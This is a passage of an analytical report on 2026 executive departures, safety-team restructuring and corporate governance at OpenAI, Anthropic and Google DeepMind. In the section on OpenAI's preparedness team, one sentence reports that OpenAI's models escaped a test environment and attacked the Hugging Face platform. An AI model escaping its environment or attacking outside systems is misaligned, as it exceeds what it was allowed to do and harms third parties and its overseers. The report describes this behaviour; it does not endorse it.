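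The changes in April involved much more senior executives. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products and was Altman's deputy, went on medical leave, and Greg Brockman took over her product organisation. In March she had told staff not to be "distracted by side quests", according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026). Brad Lightcap, the long-serving chief operating officer, moved to "special projects", and Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, took on some of his duties. In May OpenAI reorganised again to unify its products, and Brockman's temporary control of product strategy became permanent. The company still expected Simo back then, according to a Wired report quoted in Daring Fireball's *Greg Brockman Officially Takes Control of Products at OpenAI* (2026). In July she became a part-time adviser instead.

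Brockman, who had spent the last months of 2024 on sabbatical, was now in charge of both product strategy and computing infrastructure. This should make coordination easier, since two executives no longer have to agree on chips for a product launch. It also means that anyone who loses an argument with him can appeal only to Altman.

Executives left throughout these changes. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues*, Business Insider counted 13 senior departures in 2026 by 21 August, and Chris Malone, the head of data centres, became the fourteenth. Other counts define seniority differently. 智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026) counted at least 11 departures between April and mid-July, including three leaders of the Stargate data-centre project who went to Meta.

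The reasons varied widely. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) and Open Magazine's *Meet Brad Lightcap* (2026) cover the August exits. The table lists these alongside earlier ones.

| Executive | What happened to the job first | Left in 2026 | Reason given or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jerry Tworek, vice-president of research | Leaders refused him chips and staff | January | Wanted to do other research (The Irish Times) |
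| Kevin Weil, former chief product officer | Moved to research and started OpenAI for Science | April | OpenAI was splitting up his division (The Decoder) |
| Bill Peebles, head of Sora research | OpenAI closed the Sora app | April | Apparently the same restructuring (The Decoder) |
| Srinivas Narayanan, technology chief for business applications | No change reported | April | To look after his parents (The Decoder) |
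| Fidji Simo, Altman's deputy | Medical leave | July, became an adviser | Illness (Axios) |
| Brad Lightcap, former chief operating officer | Moved to special projects | August | To start something new (Open Magazine) |
| Denise Dresser, chief revenue officer | Took on some of Lightcap's duties | August | A change in corporate focus, as Brockman framed it (Axios) |
| Chris Malone, head of data centres | Got a new boss, and three people took over his work | August | Neither he nor OpenAI gave one (TechRadar) |

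Tworek plainly left over the company's direction, and Peebles and Weil probably did too. The reasons were personal for Narayanan, Simo and Kate Rouch, the chief marketing officer, who stepped down in April for cancer treatment and hoped to return in a smaller role. There is little reason to doubt the explanation for Simo, whose medical leave had begun months earlier. Colleagues complained that she was still too involved. One person told the Financial Times that she was exerting influence behind the scenes and that executives were competing for Altman's attention. OpenAI replied that she was doing her job as an adviser.

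Lightcap's reasons for leaving are less clear. He may well have wanted to start something, but he had lost his main job four months before. Weil and Achiam also moved to new or loosely defined posts before they left, which the Financial Times saw as a pattern. Such a post can be a polite way to push someone out or a way to keep someone valuable a little longer. Lightcap's had at least some real duties, including selling AI to businesses through a joint venture with private equity firms, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI expands COO Brad Lightcap’s role as AGI chief steps away*, which treated the move as a promotion.

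A demotion did not always lead to an exit, either. Friar, the chief financial officer, doubted that OpenAI was ready to go public and could pay for the servers it had committed to. Peers wrote in *OpenAI's Never-Ending Soap Opera* that Altman had shut her out of some key meetings and made her report to one of his subordinates, and thought she was at risk of being replaced. She was still in the post that autumn, by which time OpenAI had postponed its listing. In Hirschman's terms she had used voice, and the company ended up closer to her view on the timing of the listing, though perhaps for other reasons.

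### What happened to the preparedness team

OpenAI also reorganised its safety teams. In July Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left as OpenAI put one executive in charge of both research and safety, Engadget's Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Achiam left the same month, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had left by mid-August.

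OpenAI set up its preparedness team in December 2023 to assess whether new models could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. The newsletter Obsolete has described how the team's leaders kept changing. The last, Dylan Scandinaro, came from Anthropic in February 2026 and led it for about five months. In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff elsewhere in the company. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI's own models had escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

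"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told TNW on 18 August, according to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Engadget accepted this and apologised to its readers. Its article *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) reports that the only change is that Scandinaro no longer leads the team. TNW kept its article up with the denial at the top, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

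Nobody disputes that senior people now each cover one kind of risk, or that Scandinaro has moved to studying AI systems that improve themselves. The two accounts differ over whether specialists who report to a general head of safety still make up a preparedness team. For safety, it matters more who can hold back a model. OpenAI slowed its next model in early August because of the model's hacking abilities, so some check still worked after the change, but TNW pointed out that the company hadn't said who made that decision.

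There is a decent argument for spreading the work out. Warnings from a central team can go unread, while a specialist who works beside the engineers can get a problem fixed early. Brockman defended the changes as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. But a specialist who shares a boss with the people trying to launch a model may find it harder to object. One insider described "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that the company wasn't paying enough attention.

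### The case for doing less

OpenAI defends all this by saying that it was trying to do too much, as Murati had complained in 2022. By 2025 it was competing in chatbots, coding agents, image generation, hardware and other areas, and every project needed chips. In 2026 it dropped Sora, a shopping feature and an "adult mode" for ChatGPT, and began to combine its chatbot, coding tool and browser into one app. Companies routinely close weaker projects, and the people who ran them often leave even when the decision is right.

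Some outsiders saw the executive exits the same way. An investor with a large stake told the Financial Times that companies commonly tidy up before a listing, and that some of the executives had left for health reasons. One of Axios's sources called the departures a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders. OpenAI said it wasn't afraid of organisational change. Its annualised revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, rose from $24 billion at the end of 2025 to about $40 billion in August. Most of the increase came from a new general-purpose model, GPT-5.6. That is what one would expect if concentrating on the main models was a good idea, although Anthropic was growing faster.

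Two people told the Financial Times that employees were exhausted and frustrated by the repeated changes. OpenAI had recently bought back nearly $7 billion of shares from staff, some of whom received more than $10 million, and some employees saw the sale as a chance to leave. Equity was also not enough to keep Dresser, who may have given up substantial compensation by leaving within a year, according to TechCentral.ie's *Departure of OpenAI top executives causes unrest among investors ahead of IPO* (2026).

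Robotics is a good test of OpenAI's reasoning, because the company gave a technical reason that outsiders can partly check. In November it broke up its stand-alone robotics team. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* that the researchers joined the main research group under Mark Chen, while the hardware and applied staff went to Brockman's side of the company. 宋 (2026) notes in *OpenAI撤销成立166天的机器人团队，将研究人员并入模型主线* that Altman had announced OpenAI Robotics, with 19 job openings, only 166 days earlier. OpenAI had been rebuilding its robotics work since 2024, after closing an earlier team in 2020, so it was less impulsive than the 166 days suggest. Still, the change seems to have been sudden. OpenAI had registered a booth at a robotics conference that week, and the booth was empty when Shao visited.

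A spokesperson told Shao that OpenAI was still committed to robots. The spokesperson said its researchers had expected at the start of the year to build on video models such as Sora, but had since found that its general-purpose models could control robots directly. Nvidia's tests give this some support. In October it reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, scored 74.8% on a set of robot tasks when it worked through Codex and 66.3% when it generated the actions directly, compared with 51% for a specialised system. But people in the robotics industry told 宋 that such models still can't replace specialised ones. OpenAI also had a financial reason to cut back, because it had reportedly lost $10.9 billion on its operations in the third quarter. The technical and financial explanations could both be true.

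In a memo on 3 December 2026, Brockman told staff that revenue would now be the company's most important business measure, ahead of weekly users. If the same computing power could bring in more users in one region or more expected revenue in another, they should normally choose the revenue. Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* quotes the memo, which CNBC had seen. Brockman argued that revenue pays for research and for making AI cheaper, but he also told staff to resist business pressures that "get in the way of the mission". The Wall Street Journal reported around the same time that annualised revenue had stayed at roughly $50 billion since the end of September, about 20% below OpenAI's internal goal.

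Brockman's rule gives managers a common way to compare claims on the same chips, which may reduce personal quarrels over them. He wants staff to count "time-discounted" revenue, so money that arrives later is worth less. It is unclear from reports of the memo whether executives will apply the same rule to research credits. If they do, a project like Tworek's will have an even harder time getting chips.

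## Anthropic: a founding group that left OpenAI and stayed together

All seven of Anthropic's co-founders still worked there when it went public in November 2026, nearly six years after they left OpenAI. In that time, OpenAI lost its chief scientist, its chief technology officer and well over a dozen other senior people. The two companies competed for the same researchers and chips, and Anthropic's staff grew about as fast as OpenAI's, so neither competition nor growth explains the difference.

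### Two accounts of the split

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and became its vice-president for research. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that he wrote most of the company's charter, which commits it to developing powerful AI safely. His sister Daniela was vice-president of safety and policy. They and several colleagues left in 2020 and founded Anthropic early the next year.

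Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) says the founders left over disagreements about AI safety, and other reports add that they disliked OpenAI's increasingly commercial direction. Amodei has consistently said the disagreement was about principles rather than personal conflict. Eastern Eye's *Why Dario Amodei went from leaving OpenAI over principles* quotes him as saying it was "incredibly unproductive" to argue endlessly with another organisation's vision. In Hirschman's terms, he had tried voice and decided that exit would achieve more.

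On OpenAI's side, Ilya Sutskever testified that Amodei had wanted to run all of the company's research and have Greg Brockman fired, which sounds more like a power struggle. The two accounts are compatible, because a research chief who thought the company was becoming unsafe would have a principled reason to want control of its research. But Anthropic recruits staff and wins customers partly on the story that its founders left over safety, so the founders have an interest in leaving out any power struggle.

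In November 2023 the founders had a chance to take over OpenAI through a merger. Observer reports that Amodei rejected the proposal, but Sutskever's account of the talks suggests that Anthropic's leaders were more tempted than a flat rejection implies.

### Who counts as a founder

Anthropic's prospectus lists seven co-founders: the two Amodeis, Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Christopher Olah, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan. Kaplan is included although he was a physics professor who had consulted for OpenAI. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, is not on the list. The company acknowledges that he is "often referred to as a co-founder", but Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that he has no part in the founders' voting control.

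Anthropic doesn't seem to have made its founding group look more united by leaving out founders who quit. Time already counted seven founders in 2024, and adding Mann would not add a departure.

The founders have also stayed when their jobs changed. McCandlish was chief technology officer until October 2025, when Rahul Patil joined from the payments company Stripe and replaced him. McCandlish became chief architect, and both men report to Daniela Amodei. At OpenAI, several executives who similarly lost their main job left within months. A year later McCandlish was still at Anthropic, with the same vote and nearly the same number of shares as the chief executive.

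### Old colleagues and housemates

Some of the founders have known each other for more than a decade. The Amodeis shared a house in San Francisco with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and more than half of Anthropic's founding team lived there over the years. These details come from a Wall Street Journal profile, which Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s “Weird” Billionaire Boss Once Had A Plan To Pacify The Masses* (2026) summarises. Karnofsky later married Daniela Amodei and joined Anthropic in 2025.

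Anthropic's founders had already taken the same side in a serious dispute before they started the company. Anyone who disagreed with Amodei in 2020 could stay at OpenAI, so the split sorted people by their views better than any later hiring process could. Long acquaintance can't be the whole explanation for the founders staying together, because Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had also worked together for years before November 2023.

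Close ties have drawbacks for outsiders. Daniela Amodei chairs the board that oversees her brother. She also sits on the committee that nominates directors, under an exemption from Nasdaq's usual independence rules, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

### Hiring people who believe in the mission

Amodei told investors in November 2026 that he spends 40% or 50% of his time on talent and culture. Gomez reports in *Anthropic CEO sells investors on safety, 'no jerks' culture* that every hire goes through a culture interview and that the company has turned down technically gifted candidates who did not fit. Amodei said he didn't want people who "try to steal the show" or who weren't "oriented towards the public benefit".

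The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*, citing Axios, reports that Anthropic asks job candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. The question is a good one for people who haven't heard it, but newspapers have now printed it, and a candidate with millions of dollars at stake can easily work out the right answer. The interview is probably better at putting off people who find such questions silly than at catching people who lie.

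The company keeps teaching employees its mission after hiring them. Amodei holds all-staff sessions called "Dario Vision Quests", and staff receive bound copies of his 14,000-word essay on what AI could achieve. In the filing, Anthropic described its culture as a "low-ego, truth-seeking environment" and as an advantage over competitors.

Some observers are more critical of this culture. According to The Week's *Anthropic*, a former employee told The Washington Post that many colleagues think it "responsible" for the firm to gain more power because they believe they are building AI for everyone's benefit. If that's accurate, selecting for belief in the mission may have removed some of the people most likely to ask whether Anthropic should be racing at all. High cohesion carries this risk, and a low resignation rate doesn't rule it out.

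Growth has also strained the hiring process. The workforce grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by 30 September 2026, according to figures from the filing reported by IBTimes UK. At least 82% of the staff had therefore joined in the previous 21 months. The founders' history together is very little evidence of how these newer employees would behave in a crisis.

### Equal stakes for the founders

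The seven founders own nearly equal stakes in the company. Before the offering, according to a Financial Express article also titled *Anthropic-IPO*, their holdings ranged from Dario Amodei's 240.6 million Class A shares to Tom Brown's 244.2 million, a difference of about 1.5%. Each founder then sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering at $83 a share, for about $280 million each.

Start-up founders often divide shares by rank or by who had the idea, and they may come to resent the division once the shares are worth billions. At Anthropic, the head of interpretability research, who studies what happens inside AI models, has a stake worth about as much as the chief executive's, so neither could use the other's stake to argue for a larger one. Equal shares also make it easier for a founder to accept a smaller job, as McCandlish did, because his title has little effect on his wealth.

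Pay is less equal. Dario Amodei received nearly $18 million in 2025, mostly in stock and options, and his sister received $16.4 million, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Both amounts are tiny compared with stakes worth about $20 billion each.

All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. The pledges are not binding, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, so they don't yet prove that money doesn't matter to the founders.

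### Refusing to match outside offers

In the summer of 2025, Meta approached several Anthropic employees with offers reportedly worth tens of millions of dollars. Amodei told staff that the company would not make individual counter-offers. He said on a podcast that an employee shouldn't earn ten times more than an equally skilled colleague because Mark Zuckerberg happened to pick them. He also said that Meta was trying to buy "alignment with the mission", which "cannot be bought".

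A company that matches an outside offer keeps one person but shows everyone else that the way to get a raise is to talk to a competitor. Colleagues who hear about the raise may want one too, or resent not getting it. A company that never matches offers gives its staff no reason to collect them as bargaining chips, although it will lose people who really want the money.

Anthropic lost at least two engineers to Meta, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Both had previously worked at Meta for several years, so they are poor examples of people leaving for money alone. Amodei claimed on a podcast that some employees "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg", but he was unlikely to mention publicly any who were considering leaving.

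The policy was also fairly easy for Anthropic to keep at the time because its valuation was rising. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025, $183 billion in September and $350 billion in November. An employee with unvested shares could refuse Meta's offer and still expect to become very rich. A company with a falling valuation would find the same policy much harder to keep.

### How the founders and the trust share control

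Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, lists five classes of common stock on its cover page.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Investors, staff and founders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | The founders' company, with a single share | 50.1% on general shareholder matters | No |
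| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The founders own too little stock to control the company without the Class F share. After the offering, the seven founders each held about 3.2% of the Class A shares, for a total of roughly 22%. The Class F share belongs to Founder LLC, whose only initial members are the founders. That share always carries 50.1% of the vote, however many new shares Anthropic issues.

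Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority normally decides how to cast the Class F share, although some decisions need a higher threshold. If four founders oppose a shareholder proposal, they can direct the share's entire 50.1% of the vote against it, and it fails even if every outside investor supports it. Dario Amodei and his sister would need two more founders to do this.

If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F share generally follows the votes of the Class A holders, subject to a quorum, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. If one founder were absent and the others split three to three, the Class A holders would decide. The founders therefore have a good reason to settle disagreements before a vote, since they would all lose control in a deadlock.

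Founders who quit Anthropic also lose their vote in Founder LLC, so one who resigns in protest leaves the decision to the people he or she disagreed with. Founders lose the vote too if they die, are removed for "cause" or sell too many shares. The limit on sales is very loose, because founders can sell or give away 98% of the stock they held at the offering before it applies. They can therefore honour their charitable pledges and keep their votes.

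The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate source of authority. Anthropic intends it to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Its trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, and Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader who chairs the trust. The trust's Class T share lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. The founders and Class A holders elect the other three, two of whom are the Amodeis. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* concludes that it can't, because the trust has no direct power to dismiss Dario Amodei, the CEO. The trust could, however, elect four directors who would dismiss him.

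Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors in November 2023 that the events at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic. That overstates the difference in formal powers, since at both companies a board majority that the chief executive doesn't choose could dismiss him. The companies differ more clearly in how employees could respond to a dismissal. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to get their chief executive back. On thezvi's reading of the filing, Anthropic's founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, so its staff might be able to use their votes instead.

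This also makes the trust a weaker check on the founders. If employees mostly share the founders' beliefs, and Anthropic hires them partly for that, the trust can win a serious dispute only when the staff are divided or agree with it. The same blogger thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described a smaller role for the employee shares, as tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues.

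The founders' control has no fixed end date, but it depends on enough of them staying. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. Successors can take a founder's place, according to The Straits Times, so the arrangement could outlast the original seven. Once the Class F share is gone, Class A holders alone elect the minority of directors, and the trust still chooses the majority. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover of the board harder.

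Power could become quite concentrated before that point. If only three founders remained, two could normally direct 50.1% of the vote, and those two could be the Amodei siblings.

None of this can explain why the founders stayed together from 2021 to 2025. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares the seven drafts of Anthropic's S-1 and finds no founder share in the first draft, which left control with the trust. Lawyers added the founder share in a later amendment. The seven founders already trusted each other when they agreed to share control, and the structure now gives them more reasons to stay on good terms.

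### Do people stay because the shares keep rising?

Anthropic reported "regrettable attrition" of 1% over the 12 months to September 2026 and credited its culture. The term normally means departures of people the company wanted to keep. Managers decide which departures count, and they may count fewer when the company is about to sell shares. The figure is still low enough to suggest that few valued employees left. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, also found that Anthropic kept more of its early hires than its main competitors did.

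The rival explanation is that hardly anyone leaves a company whose shares have risen this much. Stock made up nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's personnel costs in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. Option holders could buy shares at an average of $2.89, and the public paid $83 in November. An employee who resigned just before the listing to join a competitor could have given up a fortune in unvested shares.

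This explanation is weak for the founders. Options and restricted stock, meaning shares received later under certain conditions, make up only about 1% of each founder's holding, so they would probably have kept nearly all of their wealth if they had resigned. They also stayed when the company was small, with $41 million in revenue in 2023. But someone with $20 billion in Anthropic stock has a strong reason not to start a public fight that could hurt its price, so money may well have kept some disagreements private.

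OpenAI's valuation also rose enormously between 2023 and 2026, but its leaders still left, including some who gave up a lot of stock. A rising valuation is evidently not enough to keep a company's leaders together.

The two explanations are much harder to separate for ordinary staff. Michael Shamos, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, says in Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war* that a lab's attraction is "cyclic" and depends on whose model is best at the moment. The third quarter of 2026 was a small test of this, because Anthropic's models seem to have lost ground to OpenAI's. Regrettable attrition for the year remained at 1%. But a bad quarter may not show up in an annual figure, and people who were unhappy that summer had an obvious reason to wait for the listing.

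Apart from belief and money, another possible explanation is that Anthropic has fewer kinds of product to quarrel over. It said in the filing that it had chosen not to develop image and video generators so it could direct its computing power to research and safety. OpenAI built a video team, ran short of chips, closed the app and lost the team's leader, whereas Anthropic had no such team to take chips away from.

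### What the listing changes

Axios reported that Amodei worries about recruits who come for the money, though Anthropic had not commented publicly on the report. If the report is right, he doesn't fully trust the company's culture interview. His concern fits the timing, because people who joined in the last year before the listing could expect a very large and fairly quick gain.

The November listing raised about $81 billion. The company should now attract fortune-seekers a little less, since new recruits receive shares at a public price instead of a private one that may soon multiply. By the second day, the share price had already fallen back towards $83. Keeping existing staff may become harder. Nearly all 5,300 employees are now millionaires, according to The Week, and as they become free to sell their shares, more of them will be able to afford to leave. They will also find it easier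 to object, because an engineer with several million dollars has less to fear from an angry manager.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The founders have enough votes to keep that promise even if other shareholders object, but a long pause would reduce the wealth of the employees who have to carry it out.

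The first real evidence on whether staff stay because of their shares should come in 2027, when employees can sell much more of their stock after the annual results. Restrictions on some of the founders' shares can last longer, up to 365 days, The Tech Portal reports.

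## Google DeepMind: merging two research groups and losing senior scientists

For nine years, Google ran two leading AI research groups separately. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and stayed in charge after Google bought it in 2014 for around $650 million. Jeff Dean, one of Google's earliest engineers, co-founded Google Brain in the United States in 2011. Reuters reporter Cai says the two men were Google's leading AI figures for years before the merger.

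DeepMind preferred long projects on hard problems, such as AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, and AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Brain worked closer to Google's products. By 2016 it had created over 1,000 deep-learning projects, which improved services such as YouTube and translation, according to Fortune (2016). By 2022 both groups were also training large language models, PaLM at Brain and Chinchilla at DeepMind, so Google was paying twice for much of the same work and splitting its chips between the two groups.

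DeepMind also wanted more independence than Google would give it. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years asking for a legal structure like a non-profit's, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google refused. Reuters' *Google's DeepMind shakeup reflects drive to make Gemini an AI leader* describes DeepMind gradually losing autonomy after Google bought it, as Google pushed for DeepMind's work to support more of Google's software and earn more money.

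### The merger of April 2023

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google feared for its search business and declared a "code red". It merged the two groups in April 2023. In *Google DeepMind*, their announcement to staff, Pichai and Hassabis wrote only of the faster pace of progress and didn't mention ChatGPT, but the timing leaves little doubt that the merger was a response to it.

Hassabis became chief executive of the combined unit, Google DeepMind. Dean became Google's chief scientist and reported to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, so neither of the two groups' leaders had to work for the other. The rest of Google Research, including its work on quantum computing, health and responsible AI, stayed outside the merger under James Manyika.

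Dean's first big project was a series of models that could handle images and sound as well as text. The series became Gemini and replaced the two groups' competing language models. In *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, an interview published by The Transcript Desk, Dean traced the name to the Latin word for twins.

The merger seems to have worked quite well at first. Google released the first Gemini model eight months later. In October 2024 it moved the Gemini app's team into DeepMind to get user feedback to researchers sooner and new models into the app faster, according to Mynavi News' *GoogleがAIの加速に向けてGemini AppチームをDeep Mindに統合、人事異動も発表* (2024). Gemini 3 outperformed its rivals in late 2025 and led OpenAI to declare its own code red. By August 2026 the Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users.

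Having a single programme also made a wrong priority more harmful. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), a DeepMind engineer said that Google had neglected coding in the summer of 2025 because it was preoccupied with search traffic and with beating OpenAI at chat. Two separate groups might have set different priorities, and one might have chosen coding. Google admitted that it needed to improve at coding. Its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, missed release dates in June and July 2026 and was still unreleased in August.

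### Scientists asked to build products

Several current and former DeepMind staff said that improving and selling Gemini had displaced open-ended research, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). A former engineer said that "anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining an AI research lab", and then "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

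The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had also tightened its publication rules, adding a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Researchers found it harder to publish work that revealed weaknesses in Google's products or techniques that a competitor could use. DeepMind replied that it still supported publication and was updating its policies so that its teams could continue to contribute to the wider field.

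DeepMind's publication rules probably made it less attractive to scientists, who build their reputations on papers. But many of the people who left went to OpenAI or Anthropic, which also keep their most valuable training methods secret. The rules better explain the departures of scientists who started their own companies, such as David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo. He left after nearly 13 years to found Ineffable Intelligence in London.

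Business Insider reported in 2025 that DeepMind also used non-compete terms to keep some of its British staff from working for a rival for up to a year, while it continued to pay them. Californian law doesn't allow such terms, so an employee in California could join a rival without that wait, while a British colleague on the same project might not. A year's delay is a serious drawback in a field that changes this fast, and it may have led some people to leave before they became more senior.

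The new priorities affected even the successful AlphaFold group. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had reassigned most of the researchers who wrote the original AlphaFold paper over the previous year. Some moved to Gemini-related projects, while others went to scientific work on enzyme design, genomics or nuclear fusion, or to Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company.

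Zeki Data, a British company that tracks AI researchers through public information, found that 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors had left DeepMind. On average, about 11% of the remaining authors left each year after the paper came out in 2021, which isn't an alarming rate for technology companies. The loss is more serious than the rate suggests because the 13 included John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for the work.

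### June 2026: Shazeer and Jumper leave

Jumper left for Anthropic in June 2026, within a day of Noam Shazeer's move to OpenAI. Shazeer, one of Gemini's technical leaders, had returned to Google only in 2024, through a deal with his start-up Character.AI that reportedly cost Google $2.7 billion. Two more AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed Jumper to Anthropic.

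Colleagues told Nolan that people were leaving because rivals made aggressive offers, because they were frustrated at being behind, and because they wanted shares in a company that had not yet gone public. These explanations are general and may not be why Shazeer or Jumper left. Google replied that talent regularly moves between technology companies.

The point about shares is plausible, because Google can pay people a great deal but can't offer them a stake that might multiply in value when a company goes public. It gave some staff large retention and equity bonuses. Employees said the bonuses didn't make up for burnout, and one engineer had been working 60-hour weeks for a long time.

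According to Zeki, 25% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the 12 months to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki also reports that DeepMind made 49% of all hires of these staff across Europe, Africa and the Middle East in 2022–23, but only 18.6% three years later. Some of that fall was unavoidable, because DeepMind had dominated the region before Anthropic and the French developer Mistral began hiring there in earnest.

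Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years, also left that June, but he resigned over a deal that Google had signed with the Pentagon in April. The deal let the US military use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Turner had argued against it inside the company for months and had tried to win Dean's support. More than 580 Google employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider.

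In May, some staff in London began trying to form a union. They had been unhappy since February 2025, when Google dropped a public pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, the British conciliation service, and said it would negotiate in good faith. A union lets employees object together, which may suit people who don't want to leave or whose contracts make leaving difficult.

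### August 2026: Dean leaves and Hassabis steps back

On 5 August Google announced that Hassabis was giving up the daily management of DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over as senior vice-president, without the title of chief executive, and reports to Pichai. Minutes later, news came that Dean was leaving with three other senior researchers, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, to found a company called Discovery Loop.

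*The next chapter of our AI momentum* contains messages from Pichai and Hassabis. Hassabis told staff that AGI felt close and that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture". He also planned to give more time to Isomorphic Labs, which he still runs. Pichai wrote that the two had long been discussing such a role.

Hassabis's old job had been shrinking for some time. In June 2025 Pichai made Kavukcuoglu Google's chief AI architect, reporting directly to Pichai, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). Five sources later told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu had been overseeing model development for more than a year before August 2026. Hassabis also wrote in his farewell note that Kavukcuoglu and the other leads had been running Gemini "for a while". It is unclear how freely Hassabis gave up the rest of his job. Some DeepMind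 employees complained to Nolan that he was rarely visible, while Google said he was frequently in the London office and regularly visited California.

People inside the company also disagree about whether power has shifted. According to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind’s Hassabis steps aside*, a dozen people told the Financial Times that control was moving from London to Silicon Valley and that Google co-founder Sergey Brin had gained influence. Google denied that power was shifting and pointed out that Hassabis and much of DeepMind's leadership would stay in London. But Kavukcuoglu, who now makes the daily decisions, had moved to California the year before.

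Discovery Loop's founders gave reasons for leaving that had more to do with their new project than with Hassabis. Dean told Wired that they had all begun to see "the possibility of AI being able to automate scientific and engineering loops" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Meet Discovery Loop, AI startup launched by Google DeepMind’s top researchers*, 2026). He told the New York Times that a team outside a public company could make choices that weren't purely in the company's financial interest (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026). Soha's *Tiến sĩ người Việt Lê Viết Quốc cùng 3 “bộ não” rời* reports that Vinyals mentioned the difficulty of making big changes inside an organisation, and that Le was excited about systems that might discover new AI designs. Ghemawat had worked closely with Dean for decades, and Discovery Loop's website describes the four founders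 as old friends. Their closeness probably made it easier for them to leave together.

Pichai tried several times to persuade the four to stay. When that failed, Google became a founding investor and agreed to supply computing power. A Google spokesperson said their departure had no connection with Hassabis's move, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Google had already arranged the investment, so the four can't have been reacting to that day's announcement, though they may well have known a change was coming.

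### What followed

Leaving Google did not make it hard for Discovery Loop's founders to raise money. The company had no office when it launched, but by September Dean was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of about $50 billion, and in December the company raised $1.2 billion, according to *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* (Stanciuc, 2026).

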